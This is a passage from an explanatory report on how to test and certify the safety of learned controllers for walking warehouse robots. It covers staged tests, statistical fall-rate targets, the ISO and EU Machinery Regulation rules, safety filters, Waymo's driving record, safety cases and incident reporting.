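The first stage determines what the later ones have to test. The stated conditions might be dry concrete, slopes of up to 5 degrees and pushes of up to 50 newtons, the bound that Nguyen and colleagues used. A 30 kg trolley that rolls into the robot at 1 m/s and stops in a tenth of a second exerts an average force of 300 newtons, six times that bound. The company could keep trolleys out of the robot's aisles or train the filter for harder pushes. In the European Union, it can't simply declare such accidents out of scope, because the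 Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. So a manufacturer can narrow the operational design domain to make a guarantee easier only if the excluded events are unlikely or something else protects people from them.

The distance at which the scanner triggers braking also belongs in the first stage. If the scanner and motors take 0.2 seconds to react and the robot brakes from 1 m/s at 1 m/s², it travels 0.7 m before it stops. Safety engineers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 m/s, so someone approaching covers another 1.9 m in that time. With 0.5 m added for the reach of a leg, the robot has to start braking when the person is 3.1 m away. At half the speed, 1.8 m is enough. If shelves hide people until they are 2 m away, the robot must slow down before every corner.

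Stage 2 matters more for a gameplay filter than for most controllers, because the filter runs the simulator while the robot walks. An error in the simulated friction makes the training worse and can also make the filter approve a step that ends in a fall. Recordings of ordinary walking won't expose such an error, so the team needs to record pushes and slips, with the robot on a safety line.

Stage 3 tests timing. The gameplay filter completed about 3.5 checks a second on Nguyen and colleagues' robots. If something happens just after a check begins, the filter can't respond until the next check finishes, about 0.57 seconds later. In that time, a body that topples like a pendulum half a metre tall would, if uncorrected, lean about twelve times as far as it did at the start. The ordinary walking controller corrects some of the lean, but a filter this slow can't be the robot's only protection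 against a sudden slip.

The most important test in stage 4, which the published rope trials left out, is a conflict between the scanner and the fall filter. The scanner may order the robot to stop just as the fall filter calls for a large step, and that step may land on the person the scanner has detected. To test this, the team should put a dummy leg with a force gauge where a foot is likely to land, then pull the robot and order a stop. Someone also has to decide which system has priority, because a robot that stops and topples may do more harm than one that takes the step. The 300 runs should include attacks from independently trained adversaries, although only runs drawn at random from normal conditions support the 1% figure.

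### Combining two rates in the pilot

Stage 5 saves time by combining two measurements. If the robot falls less than once in 1,000 hours, and someone is within a metre of it for less than 1% of the time it is moving, falls with someone that close should happen less than once in 100,000 hours. Supporting that figure directly would take 300,000 hours without such a fall, or about 15 years for ten robots working eight hours a day. The 3,000 hours needed to support the fall rate alone would take the same robots about eight weeks.

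The robot is probably more likely to fall when people are close, because they bump into it and make it brake hard. The multiplication assumes that it is not. If falls were ten times as frequent when people are close, the combined rate would rise to one in 10,000 hours. Staged laboratory encounters with dummies can measure this effect before anyone relies on the multiplication.

A supervisor only partly reduces the danger of the pilot. If the supervisor takes a second to react, the robot walks 1 m before it starts braking and another 0.5 m before it stops. In a paper for national authorities, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) says more generally that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough without a workable role, training and a means of recovery.

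Supervisors also hide a controller's failures when they step in to prevent them. In their simulated window-installation study, Jin and colleagues recorded how long humans took over (12 to 15 minutes in three hours of training), how quickly takeovers became rarer, and where in the task each failure began. A warehouse pilot could record the same things, and should count every takeover as a failure unless a replay in the checked simulator shows that the robot would have coped.

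The alarm in stage 6 must distinguish a real rise in the fall rate from chance variation. Ten robots working a combined 20,000 hours or so a year would have 20 falls a year at the highest rate the pilot allows. At that rate, an alarm set at five falls in one month would go off by chance in about 3% of months. If worn joints made the rate four times as high, it would go off in about 80% of months. A retrained fallback policy goes back to stage 2.

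### What a skill-based controller would add

A controller that chooses among learned skills needs the same six stages, plus four kinds of test. The simplest is to run each skill by itself from the range of states in which the policy may choose it. For 20 skills, 300 clean runs each would total 6,000. Methods such as Zhang and Guo's choose from a continuous range of skill vectors, so there is no list to test. The team would have to either restrict the policy to a fixed set of skills or sample skills in proportion to how often the policy uses them, which would leave rare skills almost untested.

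Transitions between skills are harder to test, because a skill can end safely in a posture from which the next one fails. Twenty skills form 380 ordered pairs of different skills, and testing each pair 300 times would take 114,000 runs. A better approach is to define a set of safe handover states, such as slow walking with a level trunk, and test whether every skill that starts in this set also ends in it. This brings the total back to 6,000 runs, provided that the controller checks the state at each handover and switches to a fallback if the state is outside the set.

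The third kind of test starts the robot in states absent from the demonstrations, for example with one foot on a pallet or half-crouched after an emergency stop. The controller should usually recognise that the state is unfamiliar and hand over control rather than complete the task. Zhang and Guo's method has no fallback, so it would need one to pass.

The ability to interrupt a skill should be tested separately. Under the Machinery Regulation, nothing may prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command has been given. At 50 actions a second, a skill that runs ten fixed actions delays the stop by up to 0.2 seconds. A five-second skill, like those of the Tiago robot, could delay it by five seconds unless a lower-level system can interrupt the skill.

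### What the official rules require

As of December 2026, no finished international standard fits the warehouse robot. BSI, the British standards body, described this gap in a proposal for a new standard. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, does not address the risks of a robot moving around. ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, does not apply in industrial settings.

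ISO is writing ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap. The standard covers robots that need active control to stay upright, including four-legged ones, in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes freezers, shops and homes. It was a committee draft in mid-2026. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. The standard is therefore unlikely to be ready before 2028.

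The rules differ in how they treat learning. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report, distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. The warehouse robot has both, since its fall filter is learned and its scanner is conventional. ISO/IEC plans to follow the report with a series of specifications, TS 22440, and closed the comment period on a draft of the series' worked examples in April 2026.

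The car industry has gone further. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a sensor that can't detect a glass door. ISO/PAS 8800 applies safety engineering to AI components in road vehicles, and UL 4600 sets out what a safety argument for an autonomous product should contain. All three address problems that walking robots share, though none was written for walking robots.

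| Document | Status in December 2026 | Can a learned component perform the safety function? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (industrial robots) | Revised in 2025 | Relies on dedicated safety functions, with no special route for learned ones |
| ISO 13482 (personal care robots) | Published in 2014 | Relies on dedicated protective measures |
| ISO 25785-1 (balancing industrial robots) | Draft | Not settled |
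| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes, with compulsory outside assessment |
| EASA guidance (aviation) | Partly draft | Yes, within limits on how critical the function is |
| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | Published in 2022 | Yes, if tests cover the hazards of its limitations |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Published in 2024 | Yes, with a safety argument for the component |
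| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | First published in 2020 | Yes, if the safety case supports it |

*Robotics — Safety requirements*, the first part of ISO 10218, includes measures such as monitoring a robot's speed and its distance from people, and limiting the force of contact. A company can use a learned policy to move the robot as long as these functions keep it within limits. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that the 2025 edition spells out the reliability requirements for such functions, which earlier editions had left implicit. This is the easiest route for a robot arm because cutting the power normally makes it safe, whereas a four-legged robot collapses when it loses power.

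The Machinery Regulation allows for this difference. An emergency stop must act as fast as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements first. The robot could therefore crouch before the motors switch off. Nguyen and colleagues' fixed crouch needed no learning and withstood pulls of at least 140 newtons, so conventional software could hold the robot still. But the learned fallback must first bring a moving robot into the crouch, so it is hard to argue that the fallback has no safety function.

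If it does have one, the manufacturer probably needs an outside assessor. The regulation requires third-party assessment for six categories, including machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* confirms. Whether a network that the manufacturer froze after training counts as self-evolving is in dispute. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because its behaviour still comes from learning and is hard to predict, but Intertek sells assessments and so has an interest in the broad reading. The official guide might settle the matter, but the EU's machinery expert group, MEG (2026), was still working on it in April, and members were asking whether it would be binding.

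The regulation also requires machines with self-evolving systems to stay within their defined task and movement space, to let people correct them at all times, and to be able to record data on their safety decisions. In July 2026 the European Union moved the AI Act's technical requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation, through further legislation that must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

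EASA's rules would matter for a learned drone controller. Its formal proposal of November 2025 covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning to a draft of its broader concept paper, with comments due by August. In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency said it would initially limit how critical AI systems may be and prevent safety-related ones from learning continuously. A policy could train by trial and error before certification, but not in service.

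### Is it enough to verify the filter?

Some researchers would put nearly all the effort into the safety filter. Tomashevskiy separates the quality of the learned policy from the quality of enforcement, and proves that every action meets a safety threshold without assuming anything about how well the policy has learned. This is a great practical advantage because a company could retrain the task policy every week without repeating the safety work.

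The proof assumes that a safe alternative exists in every state the machine encounters and that the filter estimates risk correctly. In simulated driving tests, the filter cut collisions by 96% on a racetrack but by only 84% at intersections, where other vehicles cross the car's path. A warehouse where people step out of aisles is more like an intersection than a racetrack.

Verifying only the filter makes most sense when the filter is simple, such as a scanner that measures distance and triggers a stop. An adversarially trained filter consists of neural networks and a physics simulator, so it is about as hard to verify as the policy it checks.

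### Waymo and the case for operating statistics

Another view is that a controller's results, such as a car's crash rate, matter more than its design. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that society should allow self-driving cars once they are somewhat safer than human drivers, because many people would die while society waited for near-perfect cars.

Waymo's driving record is the best example of such evidence, although it isn't a test of adversarial or skill-based controllers. Its cars passed 100 million miles without a driver in 2025, and the company's own analyses have found far fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence about ordinary driving, because injury crashes are common enough to measure over that distance. Deaths are much rarer, and 100 million miles is well short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock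 calculated would be needed to support a claim about them.

A fleet with a low crash rate can still behave dangerously in rare situations. Suppose its cars sometimes drove into closed construction zones on freeways but had not yet hurt anyone. Injury statistics would not include those incidents, and such closures make up a tiny share of the miles driven, so a low average crash rate would be little evidence that the cars handle them safely. A regulator would have good reason to keep the cars off freeways without waiting for the crash rate to rise.

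Makers of warehouse robots could not easily copy this approach. Ten robots walking at 1 m/s for a combined 20,000 hours a year would cover only about 45,000 miles. There is also no obvious human baseline, because nobody keeps figures on how often human shelf inspectors fall and hit a colleague. And the statistics become available only after people have been exposed to the risk, so the first deployment has to be justified by other evidence.

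### The case for a safety case

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the main author of UL 4600, advocates a safety case: a written argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that it is acceptably unlikely to injure a worker. That would depend on smaller claims, such as that the scanner sees people in time, that falls are rare, and that falls rarely happen with someone in reach. The company lists its evidence for each smaller claim and any reasons to doubt it. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment and continued monitoring after release, but it does not prescribe particular tests or pass marks.

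A safety case can also be a long document that persuades only the people who wrote it. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and that record made them less careful with the argument.

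Even so, the safety case is the best of the three approaches for a new kind of robot. It can include both a verified filter and a record of safe hours as evidence, and it exposes assumptions that neither would reveal, such as that people don't make falls more likely. Its value depends on the assessor having the time, data and authority to reject it.

### Repeating the tests and reporting accidents

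Independent replication should come before the pilot. A second laboratory would test the frozen controller on its own robots and floor, using the same machine-made pushes and without tuning anything. If the first laboratory had no falls in 300 runs and the second had four in 100, that would be strong evidence against the 1% claim, because a robot that falls in 1% of runs has less than a 2% chance of falling four or more times in 100. The second laboratory should also try pushes it chooses itself.

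Once robots are in use, outsiders need to know about failures as well as injuries. In the United States, companies have to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road safety agency, which publishes the data. Employers have to report severe injuries at work, but if a robot falls beside someone without hurting them, there is no public record. Useful incident reporting would cover near misses and record the software version, the floor conditions and whether the filter intervened. Companies would also have to publish their total operating hours, because 20 falls could be a good or bad record depending on how long the robots had run.

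The Machinery Regulation covers part of this by requiring manufacturers to enable logs of safety software versions, kept for five years, and of safety-related decisions, kept for one. But only authorities that make a reasoned request can see these logs, so other manufacturers can't learn from them. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) notes that the legislation due by August 2028 has to reflect the AI Act's duties to monitor products after sale and to report serious incidents. Until that legislation applies, a company that wants others to trust its robot would do well to publish its failures.
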